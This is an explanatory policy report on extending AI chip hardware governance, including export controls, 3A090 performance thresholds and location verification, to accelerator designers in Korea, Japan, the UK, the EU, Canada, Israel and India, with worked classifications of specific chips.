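# Bringing AI chip designers in allied and third countries under common hardware governance rules

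## The chips, the controls and the three ways to bind a foreign designer

Hardware governance of AI means controlling AI through the chips that train and run its models. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips since October 2022, chiefly to keep them from China, and members of Congress now want exported chips to include a way to confirm that they are still where they should be. The best-known sellers, Nvidia and AMD, are American, but companies in South Korea, Japan, the UK, the EU, Canada, Israel and India also design such chips, and a rule written for American firms may not bind them. Bringing those companies under common rules is mostly a legal and diplomatic problem, though engineering limits what the law can sensibly require.

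### From design to sale

An accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first designed to draw images but also suits the many multiplications in a neural network. Other accelerators, often sold as neural processing units, do little besides AI arithmetic. Large data centres hold many thousands of accelerators.

The company whose name is on an accelerator designs the chip but seldom makes it. This designer works out the circuits with specialised software, much of it American, and sends the finished design to a foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs. A factory then packages the processor, joining it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, fast memory that supplies it with data. Server makers build the packaged chips into machines, and the designer, a distributor or a server maker sells them.

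Only a few companies supply the middle stages of this chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that leading accelerators use. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government that cannot easily give orders to a foreign designer may therefore find it easier to give them to the designer's suppliers.

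Suppose a company near Seoul, with no American parent and no American customers, designs a data-centre accelerator fast enough to count as an advanced AI chip under US rules. Its engineers use American design software. TSMC manufactures and packages the chip in Taiwan, with memory from SK Hynix. The company's four buyers are a cloud provider in Korea, a data centre in Japan, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates and an internet company in China.

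### How export control works

A government that controls exports keeps a list of sensitive goods, requires a licence to send them to certain places or people, and punishes those who ship without one. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS (2020) tells exporters to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

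The "what" is a classification number, which for advanced AI chips is mainly 3A090. That category is defined largely by performance, so the Korean accelerator can fall under it just as an Nvidia chip does. Whether the EAR apply at all to a chip designed in Korea and made in Taiwan depends on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over some goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. This section assumes for now that they do apply.

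Whether each of the four sales needs a licence also depends on its destination. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips need a licence to be sent to three groups of countries, one of which is states under a US arms embargo, including China. Since 19 November 2026 they also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Korea and Japan are on neither list, so an ordinary sale to either needs no licence.

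A sale that normally needs no licence may need one because of its end use. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that added those five countries, requires a licence for a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The sale to Japan may therefore need a licence if the Japanese buyer plans to rent most of its machines to a Chinese company over the internet.

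Whether an advanced chip going to the United Arab Emirates needs a US licence depends on the buyer. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule of July, keeps the licence requirement in general but lifts it for government agencies there and for companies on an approved list. Two Emirati AI companies are on that list, on the condition that they become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again.

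The seller needs a licence to export to China and will probably not get one. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, but only for products already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. A Korean accelerator with no American customers would seem to fail that condition, so its designer could face a stricter test than Nvidia does for a chip of similar power.

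### What a hardware requirement would add

Regulators decide whether to license an export before the chips ship. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that chip export controls depend on someone being able to confirm the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. In September 2026, C4ADS, a research group that traces illicit networks, mapped the channels through which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that BIS has few people to investigate such cases.

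Even lawful chips are hard to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but identified the facilities that house only 15% of them. The estimates show how little anyone can learn from public records about where a given chip has gone. They don't measure smuggling, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and many of the untraced chips must belong to small, legitimate owners.

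A hardware requirement is a legal duty to ship or operate accelerators with a chip security mechanism, meaning software, firmware, hardware or a physical procedure that helps show an exported chip has not been diverted. The candidates differ a good deal in what they demand:

- Location verification checks roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its signed replies to a server at a known place.
- In an audit, inspectors visit the data centre and compare the chips they find with an inventory.
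- An attestation is a company's formal statement that the chips are where they should be.
- Stronger on-chip functions, such as the tamper-proof enclosure and supervising processor that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose, could stop a chip from working outside an approved area or without a current operating licence.

The main US bill, the Chip Security Act, was not yet law in early December 2026. Inspections, attestations or location signals could satisfy it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

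For the Korean designer, which control it has to adopt matters more than the principle of having controls. It could organise attestations with a compliance officer and some contract clauses. Location verification would require secure keys in each chip, firmware to answer the signals and somebody to run the servers. Changes to the silicon would take longest. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which counts the calculations a chip performs, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. A small designer could well need longer.

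Somebody must also know where each chip is meant to be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends giving that job to a single body because a chip may change hands several times. That body could be BIS, the designers or a trusted third party. If designers get the job, the Korean company would have to track chips it no longer owns, in countries where it may have no staff.

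None of this replaces the licence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes checks on location, end user and end use. A location signal helps mainly with the first. The accelerator in Japan that serves a Chinese customer over the internet would pass every location check.

### The coverage problem

Now suppose the requirement binds only Nvidia and AMD. The Emirati company can buy an American accelerator that reports its location or a Korean one that does not. If it means to resell the chips to China, it will prefer the Korean one. Even if it has no such plan, it may not want a foreign government's tracking system in its data centre. The Washington think tank CSIS raises this worry in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, asking whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in US technology. Whatever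 the company's reason for buying the Korean chips, Nvidia loses the sale and the authorities lose track of the chips. The coverage problem is that a rule binding only some designers may put those firms at a disadvantage while leaving buyers an untracked alternative.

How serious this gap is depends on how much computing power the unbound designers can deliver. Koopmanschap and Barten base their analysis of international agreements on the principle that any capacity large enough to break the rules must be under control. By that standard, a designer that secures a sizeable share of TSMC's output leaves a much larger gap than one that ships a few thousand chips a year. Switching to a rival chip can also take time, because many AI developers have written their software around Nvidia's tools. Even a chip with fast specifications may need months of work before it runs the same models well.

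The disadvantage to the bound firms is also less certain than it looks. CSET judges that location verification would have a feasible but "non-trivial" cost, and some of that spending would benefit customers. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, urged chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. The operator of a data centre under suspicion might want such proof. But buyers who value the proof would choose tracked chips even without the rule, which is aimed at buyers who would not otherwise choose them.

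A chip can be subject to export controls without being tracked. The Korean accelerator may already need a US licence for export to China and still carry nothing to show where it ended up. Extending the hardware requirement to its designer would make it possible to check where the chip went. It would not settle whether the sale to China should go ahead, and it would do nothing about accelerators from Chinese designers such as Huawei, which no arrangement among the United States and its partners would bind.

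### Three routes and four sales

Governments have three main ways to bind the Korean designer. The test for each is which of the designer's four sales it would bind.

**US extraterritorial law.** Congress or BIS could attach the requirement to every accelerator subject to the EAR, whoever designed it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the bill's March 2026 text, which covers chips that are exported, reexported (sent from one foreign country to another) or transferred within a foreign country. On paper, that could include a sale between two companies in Seoul. The US would not need Korea's consent to write such a rule, and it has ways to press for compliance. Foundries and packaging firms must already presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule gave them fewer ways to rebut that presumption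 for designers in destinations that need a licence. BIS also warned in that rule that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US control system, though using such threats against an ally over its own chips would be a more serious step.

**Each country's own law.** Korea could impose the requirement itself and enforce it through its own officials and courts. The split supply chain makes this harder. If TSMC packages the accelerator in Taiwan and a freight company flies it straight to Abu Dhabi, the chip never enters Korea, so a law that applies only to goods leaving Korean territory would not cover it. Korea would need to regulate the seller as well as the shipment. Japan, the UK, Israel and other countries would each have to do the same for their own designers, or buyers would get untracked chips from a country that had not.

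A limited group of countries could sign a **plurilateral agreement**, in which they adopt one requirement and accept each other's checks. The agreement binds governments, so each must still turn it into duties for its companies. Its advantage over separate national laws is that no member has to burden its designers before the others do.

| Sale of the Korean accelerator | US extraterritorial law | Korean law | Agreement that Korea has joined |
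|---|---|---|---|
| To a cloud provider in Korea | Bound if the EAR apply to the chip and the duty covers transfers inside Korea | Bound only by a rule on imports or domestic sales, because this is not an export from Korea | Bound if members promise to cover sales at home |
| To a data centre in Japan | Bound if the EAR apply and the duty does not depend on needing a licence | Bound if the law covers direct shipments from Taiwan | Bound; Japan could help with checks if it is a member |
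| To an AI company in the Emirates | Bound if the EAR apply and approved buyers get no exemption | Bound on the same condition as the sale to Japan | Bound, but inspections need Emirati consent |
| To an internet company in China | Licence probably refused; the duty matters only if BIS approves the sale | Depends first on whether Korea permits the sale | Depends first on whether members share a licensing policy |

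The table covers only the designer's own sales, and much diversion happens later. If the Emirati company resells its accelerators to a buyer in China, the shipment counts as a reexport under US law, and the US claims authority over it if the EAR apply to the chip. Korea has less authority over a foreign company shipping from a foreign port, and would probably have to rely on conditions it had required the designer to put in the original contract. An agreement would oblige the Emirates to act only if they had joined it. A location check might still show that the chips had moved, but someone would need both a duty to report it and the power to act on it.

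## Listing the designers and deciding which of their chips are covered

Whichever route governments choose, a regulator needs a list of the companies that design accelerators and a list of the chips powerful enough to be covered before it can impose rules on anyone. The company list shows which companies to contact and which government has authority over each. The chip list exempts products that nobody needs to track, since some of these companies earn most of their revenue from processors for cameras and cars.

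No official census of AI chip designers or their chips exists. The BIS list of approved designers covers only firms whose word foundries may accept, and in early 2025 the law firm Covington described it as mostly Western multinationals. The *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) comes closer, collecting commercial accelerators with publicly announced figures for peak performance and peak power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page has a database of more than 180 accelerators. Either would save a regulator much work, but the US test for an advanced chip also uses the area of the silicon, which designers often leave off their datasheets.

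### The companies, country by country

The table is based on what the companies had announced by early 2026. Chip start-ups get bought, run out of money or change plans within months, so a regulator would have to recheck every row before relying on it.

| Country | Designer | Headquarters and owner | Main data-centre chip and foundry | Customers and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Rebellions | Seongnam; private, with SK Telecom, KT and Arm among its shareholders | Rebel-Quad; Samsung | Operating; Korean telecoms companies use its earlier Atom chips |
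| South Korea | FuriosaAI | Seoul; private, turned down an offer from Meta in 2025 | RNGD; TSMC | Operating; LG is a customer, and a first batch of 4,000 production units arrived in January 2026 |
| South Korea | Samsung Electronics | Suwon; listed | None on sale | Makes memory, and manufactures other companies' designs |
| Japan | Preferred Networks | Tokyo; private | MN-Core 2; TSMC | Operating; uses the chips itself and sells machines and cloud access |
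| Japan | Fujitsu | Kawasaki; listed | Monaka, a central processor due in 2027; TSMC | Operating; no current AI accelerator |
| UK | Graphcore | Bristol; SoftBank of Japan bought it in 2024 | Bow IPU; TSMC | Operating as a SoftBank subsidiary |
| UK | Fractile | London; private | In development | No chip on sale |
| UK | Olix | London; private | In development | No chip on sale |
| UK | Arm | Cambridge; listed in New York, with SoftBank as majority owner | A central processor announced in 2026; TSMC | Operating; mainly licenses designs to others |
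| EU | Axelera AI | Eindhoven, Netherlands; private | Titania, in development | Operating; sells smaller chips for local use |
| EU | VSORA | Near Paris, France; private | Jotunn8; TSMC | Sent its design for manufacture in 2025 |
| EU | SiPearl | Near Paris, France; private | Rhea1, a central processor; TSMC | Operating; its processor is meant for a European supercomputer |
| EU | Openchip | Barcelona, Spain; private | In development | No chip on sale |
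| Canada | Tenstorrent | Began in Toronto, now in Santa Clara, California; private | Blackhole; TSMC | Operating; sells cards and workstations and licenses designs |
| Canada | Taalas | Toronto; private | HC1; TSMC | Showed its first chip in February 2026 |
| Israel | Hailo | Tel Aviv; private | None; makes chips for devices | Operating; sells to makers of cameras, cars and small computers |
| Israel | NextSilicon | Givatayim; private | Maverick-2; TSMC | Operating; a US national laboratory is a customer |
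| Israel | Habana Labs | Israel; Intel of the US bought it in 2019 | Gaudi 3; TSMC | Intel sells the chip through server makers |
| India | C-DAC | Pune; a government research body | Aum, a central processor in development | No volume production |
| India | Krutrim | Bengaluru; private | Bodhi, announced in 2024 | No shipments announced |

Nine of the twenty designers have a data-centre accelerator on the market or close to it: Rebellions, FuriosaAI, Preferred Networks, Graphcore, VSORA, Tenstorrent, Taalas, NextSilicon and Habana. Of the other eleven, Fujitsu, Arm, SiPearl and C-DAC design central processors, the general-purpose chips that run a server's other software. Samsung, Fractile, Olix, Openchip and Krutrim had no data-centre accelerator to sell. Hailo and Axelera sell mostly edge chips, which run AI inside a device or on a local machine.

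TSMC manufactures chips for eight of the nine designers. Rebellions, which has one of the fastest chips on the list, uses Samsung instead, so a government that worked only through TSMC would miss Rebellions.

### Firms that are foreign in location only

Habana's engineers work in Israel, but a US official who wanted location verification in Gaudi accelerators could raise it with its parent, Intel, in California. Tenstorrent still has many engineers in Toronto, though its headquarters are now in Santa Clara. A firm with a US parent or headquarters has executives, assets and contracts within easy reach of US authorities, while Rebellions has far fewer. That US connection does not by itself put every chip the firm makes abroad under the EAR. Setting aside Habana and Tenstorrent leaves seven of the nine designers as the hard cases.

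Some American chip programmes also have foreign origins. Amazon, now among the world's largest designers of accelerators, built its chip unit from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company it bought in 2015. An inventory based on where engineers work would attribute part of Amazon's output to Israel, while one based on the parent company would attribute all of it to the United States. A regulator using the second method could easily overlook any authority Israel might have over design work done there.

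Graphcore is British and its owner, SoftBank, is Japanese, so either of two governments outside the United States could probably bind it. Britain can regulate Graphcore's exports, and Japan can put pressure on SoftBank. But if only one of them adopted a requirement, SoftBank might be able to shift later designs to the other country.

When BIS decides whose performance figures a foundry may accept, it already considers where the designer is headquartered and whether its ultimate parent is based in China or another arms-embargoed country. An inventory of designers for hardware rules would need to record both facts.

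The list would also need to record who orders the chips from the foundry, since that isn't always the company whose name is on them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Google designs the architecture of its TPU accelerators, while the American chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC. If a foreign designer used a similar partner in a third country, each company could claim that a duty on "the designer" applied to the other.

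### The two measures in 3A090

A company goes on the list because of what it sells, and 3A090 sorts chips mainly by two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each of these steps as two operations. Datasheets normally count this way already, so in practice the calculation is the advertised trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation.

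A chip's TPP can change a lot depending on which speed is used to calculate it. Many chips run faster if half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, and advertisements often quote that "sparse" speed, but TPP uses the dense speed. A chip also has different speeds at different bit lengths, and its TPP is the highest score among them. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

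Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and the applicable area covers the logic dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors. BIS added this measure so that buyers couldn't get around a limit on big chips by assembling many small, efficient ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the thresholds:

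| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Neither paragraph applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 whose maker did not design or market it for data centres. That text dates from February 2025, and BIS has amended the surrounding rules several times since, so anyone classifying a chip should take the thresholds from the current Code of Federal Regulations. The licence table in the same document is out of date, because it required a licence for 3A090.a chips worldwide and one is now required only for certain groups of countries.

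Designers build chips to fall just under these thresholds. Coverage under the first version of 3A090, from 2022, also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its main products that it could still sell to China. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with simplified paragraphs a and b, which covered both chips. Nvidia then made the H20. At about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, it had a TPP of roughly 2,370, just under 2,400, and its large die kept its density below 3.2. The US government extended controls to the H20 anyway in April 2025 and loosened them later that year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A foreign designer could expect similar treatment if it sold large numbers of a chip just under the thresholds.

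### Four chips worked through

The figures below are the companies' own.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | TPP | Die area | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions Rebel-Quad | About 2,000 | About 16,000 | Not needed | Not needed | 3A090.a |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | 512 | 4,096 | 653 mm² | 6.3 | 3A090.a |
| Axelera Metis | 214 | 1,712 | About 144 mm² | About 12 | Outside, as long as it is an edge product |
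| Hailo-8 | 26 | 208 | Not needed | Not needed | Outside |

Rebel-Quad is clearly covered. It scores more than three times the 4,800 threshold, about the same as an H100, so its area doesn't matter. The package holds four dies, but they form one finished chip and their scores add together.

FuriosaAI's RNGD is the borderline case. Its 512 trillion operations per second, multiplied by 8 bits, give a score of 4,096, which is below the 4,800 threshold. It is still covered by 3A090.a because of its performance density. A data-centre chip with this score meets the density threshold of 5.92 if its die is no larger than about 692 square millimetres (4,096 divided by 5.92), and RNGD's die is 653 square millimetres.

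FuriosaAI could not take its RNGD chip out of 3A090 by making the die somewhat larger. A die of 700 square millimetres would only move the chip from paragraph a to paragraph b. To fall below 1.6, the lowest density that paragraph b covers, the die would have to exceed 2,560 square millimetres, about three times the largest that a lithography machine can normally print in one piece. A hardware requirement limited to 3A090.a would therefore give designers of mid-range chips a reason to make their dies a little larger, which covering both paragraphs would avoid.

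Slowing the chip would work better. At RNGD's present size, neither paragraph would cover it if its TPP fell below about 2,090, roughly half its current score. FuriosaAI could sell such a version, but few data centres would want it if they could buy the full-speed one.

Whether Axelera's Metis chip is covered depends on how the company markets it. Its TPP is above 1,600 and its density is about twice the 5.92 threshold, so on those numbers alone it would fall under 3A090.a. But Axelera sells it for uses such as analysing video on site, so the exclusion for chips not meant for data centres applies. If Axelera began to advertise the same chip for data centres, it would be covered. The company also offers a card with four Metis chips. Their combined TPP would be more than 6,800, but the test applies to each chip separately, so the card is not covered either.

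Axelera gives the speed of its newer Europa chip as 629 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes a TPP of 5,032. A chip above 4,800 is covered even if nobody markets it for data centres, although its seller may then qualify for a licence exception. Tenstorrent's Blackhole card is in a similar position, with a TPP of around 6,000 and a price that a private enthusiast could afford.

Cheap cards can cross the main threshold because it is dated. It sits just below the score of Nvidia's A100, which first shipped in 2020 and scores 4,992, while Nvidia's B200 scores about eight times the threshold. A low threshold may be sensible for export licences to China, but using it for a tracking duty could mean following large numbers of small cards that contribute little to frontier AI.

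The formula also favors chips that are unusually fast at 16 bits. Most chips run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, but Intel's Gaudi 3 has about the same peak speed at both, roughly 1,835 trillion operations per second. Because the higher of the two scores counts, Gaudi 3 gets a TPP of about 29,400, almost double the H100's, even though Gaudi 3 is slightly slower at 8 bits. Preferred Networks' MN-Core 2, with a stated 393 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores about 6,300 and is also covered.

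Taalas's HC1 fits the categories least well. The company builds one AI model into the circuits, so the chip runs that model very quickly but cannot train a new model or run an unrelated one. A regulator could calculate the chip's total processing performance (TPP) from unpublished design data. But the chip may not be worth tracking, because a buyer who diverted a thousand of them would gain only a fast way to run a model that anyone can download.

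Central processors usually are not covered because their scores are low. The rule refers to any integrated circuit with a digital processing unit, and BIS lists graphics processors, neural processors, in-memory processors and other kinds only as examples. A server processor from Fujitsu or Arm could therefore be covered if it included a large enough AI section.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement based on a computing threshold must specify which types of chip its members will track. Their own analysis covers AI accelerators but not consumer graphics cards or central processors. This keeps the task manageable and excludes many older and general-purpose chips that lack built-in security features. They leave open whether the excluded chips could also be used to break an agreement. Among the companies in the table, the same scope would cover Rebel-Quad and RNGD and exclude Hailo's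 chips. Whether it should cover Europa and Blackhole would be open to dispute, because they are accelerators at consumer-like prices.

### How much computing power these designers supply

Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators each major designer has sold and converts the totals into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations with an H100's. This measure ignores memory speed and software, so it is only a rough guide to what a chip can do in practice.

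The middle column below sums the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026, which total about 18 million H100-equivalents since 2022. Those estimates were missing much of the last quarter of 2025 for Nvidia and Google and all of it for AMD. The right-hand column uses later figures for that quarter from *Ranked*, a Voronoi graphic on AI chip sales.

| Designer | Share of computing power sold since 2022 | Share of shipments, last quarter of 2025 |
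|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (US) | 63% | 66% |
| Google (US) | 17% | 22% |
| Amazon (US) | 10% | 5% |
| AMD (US) | 6% | 5% |
| Huawei (China) | 4% | 3% |

Epoch AI's data includes no designer from South Korea, Japan, the UK, the EU, Canada, Israel or India. Epoch AI also tracks Cambricon, a Chinese company, but not Intel's Gaudi or any of the twenty designers in the inventory. Their absence doesn't mean their share is zero. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page, the project concentrates on the largest designers, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power, and may add others as they scale up.

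The missing share is probably very small. An RNGD is worth about 0.26 of an H100, so FuriosaAI's first batch of 4,000 comes to roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 0.02% of the roughly 4.5 million that all the designers in the table shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and far smaller than the uncertainty about Amazon alone. Epoch AI estimated in January that Amazon shipped 388,000 H100-equivalents that quarter, while Voronoi later put the figure at 221,000.

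Research papers offer a check that doesn't depend on sales estimates. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often papers mention each kind of hardware. Mentions of AMD rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213, but the index finds that most attempts to challenge Nvidia are not succeeding. A start-up with a few thousand chips has almost no presence if AMD's is minor.

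### What the small share means for urgency

These designers currently make so few chips that binding them to common rules would do little to stop the diversion already happening. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. The central estimate is more than 600 times FuriosaAI's first batch. An official with a limited budget should spend it on governing American chips first.

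The gap could grow, but probably not quickly. To reach 1% of the supply in the last quarter of 2025, Rebellions would have needed to ship about 45,000 Rebel-Quads in three months, and FuriosaAI about 175,000 RNGDs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so by late 2026 each company would need to ship more than twice as many to reach 1%. Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

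Supply limits make a sudden jump even less likely. Rebel-Quad and RNGD both need high-bandwidth memory, which was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. To multiply its output, a designer would have to reserve memory and foundry capacity well ahead, so regulators could get some warning by asking the few suppliers about these reservations. Rebellions may find memory easier to get than most designers because one of its main backers is the SK group, which includes the memory maker SK Hynix.

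World share can still understate the risk from a particular sale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite evidence that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Ten thousand Rebel-Quads, about 0.2% of quarterly world supply, would make a cluster near that threshold. A buyer who wanted to avoid detection could therefore get a useful amount of computing power from a designer too small to appear in Epoch AI's charts.

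There is also a case for starting early with companies that have few or no chips to ship. Fractile, Olix and Openchip are still developing their chips, and Axelera is still developing Titania. Adding secure keys and the circuits to protect them costs least before a design goes to the foundry. If governments wait until one of these companies has a visible share of the market, the chips it has sold will already be in customers' data centres, and firmware may be the only part anyone can still change.

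## Testing whether US export law reaches a foreign-designed chip

A chip that meets the thresholds in 3A090 comes under US export rules only if it is also "subject to the EAR", the regulations' term for anything within BIS's authority. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* makes clear that being subject to the EAR doesn't by itself mean that a sale needs a licence. The Korean designer therefore has to find out, for each of its four sales, whether BIS has jurisdiction over the chip and whether the sale needs a licence. Lawmakers could tie a hardware requirement to either BIS's jurisdiction or the need for a licence, and their choice would change which sales it covered.

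A foreign-designed chip can come under the EAR in any of three main ways: it is of US origin or is in the United States, it contains enough controlled American parts, or its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment.

### Chips that are American or in America

The EAR apply to every item in the United States, including goods in transit between foreign countries. If a freight company flew the Korean accelerators from Taiwan to Brazil through Los Angeles, the accelerators would be subject to the EAR during the stopover.

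The EAR also apply to every US-origin item wherever it is, and finishing a product abroad does not necessarily change its origin. Wiggin's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* describes how Applied Materials, an American company that builds chip-manufacturing machines, sent partly built machines and parts to its Korean subsidiary, which finished them for the Chinese foundry SMIC. BIS decided that the machines were still US-origin, and that even substantial work in another country would not have changed this. By the same reasoning, a chip whose silicon TSMC made in Arizona would probably still be US-origin after packaging in Taiwan.

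The Korean accelerator, designed, made and sold outside the United States, meets neither condition.

### Counting the American parts

A foreign-made product may still have American parts inside. The de minimis rule sets how much controlled American content it can contain before that content alone makes it subject to the EAR:

US share = value of controlled US-origin parts and bundled software ÷ value of the finished product

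For most destinations, including China, the limit is 25%. For a few, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea, it is 10%.

Only "controlled" parts count toward the US share, meaning parts that would need a US licence if shipped separately to the same country. The share can therefore vary by destination. Suppose the Korean accelerator sells for $10,000 and contains $300 of ordinary American power-management chips, which need no licence for China or Japan. Its US share is zero for both countries. If the designer then replaces the SK Hynix memory with $3,000 of high-bandwidth memory made in the United States, which needs a licence for China but not for Japan, the US share rises to 30% for a sale to China and stays at zero for a sale to Japan.

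With memory from SK Hynix, the accelerator is well below the limit for every destination. But the calculation leaves out the most important American contributions, the designer's software and the machines in TSMC's factory, because they are tools and not parts of the chip.

For some goods there is no minimum share. For example, according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 control on data centres that serve Chinese companies still covers American advanced chips after a foreign company has built them into its own servers, however small their share of the value. A Korean server maker that used both Korean and American accelerators would have to account for this rule.

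### The foreign direct product rule

The advanced computing foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(h) of the EAR, can bring a foreign-designed chip under US export law because of the tools and factory equipment used to produce it. A direct product is the immediate result of using some technology or software. The rule applies only if the chip meets both a product scope, which concerns what the chip is and how it was made, and a destination scope, which concerns where it is going.

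The product scope covers the advanced chips in 3A090, computers and circuit boards that contain them, closely related products, and the technology for such chips. Rebel-Quad and RNGD fall within it, but Hailo-8 does not. Because the scope includes technology, the rule might also apply to a designer that licensed its design to a foreign manufacturer instead of shipping chips.

The item must also have an American element in its production, which can take either of two forms:

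- The chip is the direct product of technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR and belongs to one of the listed categories, which cover electronics, computers, telecommunications and encryption.
- The chip comes from a factory outside the United States, and the factory or a "major component" of it is the direct product of US-origin technology or software in the listed categories. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment.

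Some of the listed categories cover ordinary items that American companies can export to most countries without a licence. Chip-design software from American suppliers commonly falls into one of them, so the Korean accelerator probably meets the first condition. Its designer could try to avoid that by switching to software from elsewhere, but it could do very little about the second condition, because one essential machine in TSMC's factory is enough to meet it. A machine built in Japan or the Netherlands counts if it is the direct product of the listed American technology. In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security called it "extremely challenging" to exceed the chip thresholds without American technology, software and tools. Samsung's foundry is in the same position as TSMC's, so Rebellions does not avoid the second condition by using it.

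The designer does not have to inspect the factory. The EAR include a model certificate that a supplier can sign for its customers, and TSMC could use it to explain which rules apply to the chips it delivers. BIS considers the certificate useful but expects companies to make other checks.

The destination scope is simpler. A chip meets it if the seller knows the chip is going to "any location worldwide", which covers every sale. A separate clause covers chipmaking technology from companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It gives BIS authority over Chinese designs sent to foreign foundries, but does not apply to Korean designs. A buyer's headquarters matters mainly for deciding whether a sale needs a licence.

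Section 734.9 also contains direct product rules that have no performance threshold and depend on the buyer or the use. They cover, for example, chips for supercomputers in China and sales to some companies on the Entity List, the US list of restricted organisations. So a Hailo-8 could be subject to the EAR if one of those companies bought it, though probably not in an ordinary sale to a Japanese camera maker.

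### How the rule came to cover the whole world

The worldwide scope is recent. Under the version published in the Federal Register in October 2023, section 734.9(h) covered chips going to listed groups of countries, and chips going anywhere if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule did not apply if TSMC sent a Korean-designed accelerator to a Japanese-owned data centre in Japan, so BIS would have had no authority over the sale unless the chip met one of the other tests.

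In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which reworded section 734.9(h) to extend jurisdiction to chips going anywhere. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has a copy of the text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The rule would also have required a licence to send the most powerful chips to any country, including allies.

The licence requirement had exceptions. One was for companies based in 18 close partner countries, including South Korea, Japan, the UK, Canada and ten EU members, but not Israel or India. These companies had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to buyers outside the group without permission. Another exception covered small orders, up to a combined TPP of 26.9 million per buyer per year. At Rebel-Quad's TPP of about 16,000, that is roughly 1,700 accelerators. The Korean designer would have needed a licence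 or an exception for every sale, even to a customer in Seoul.

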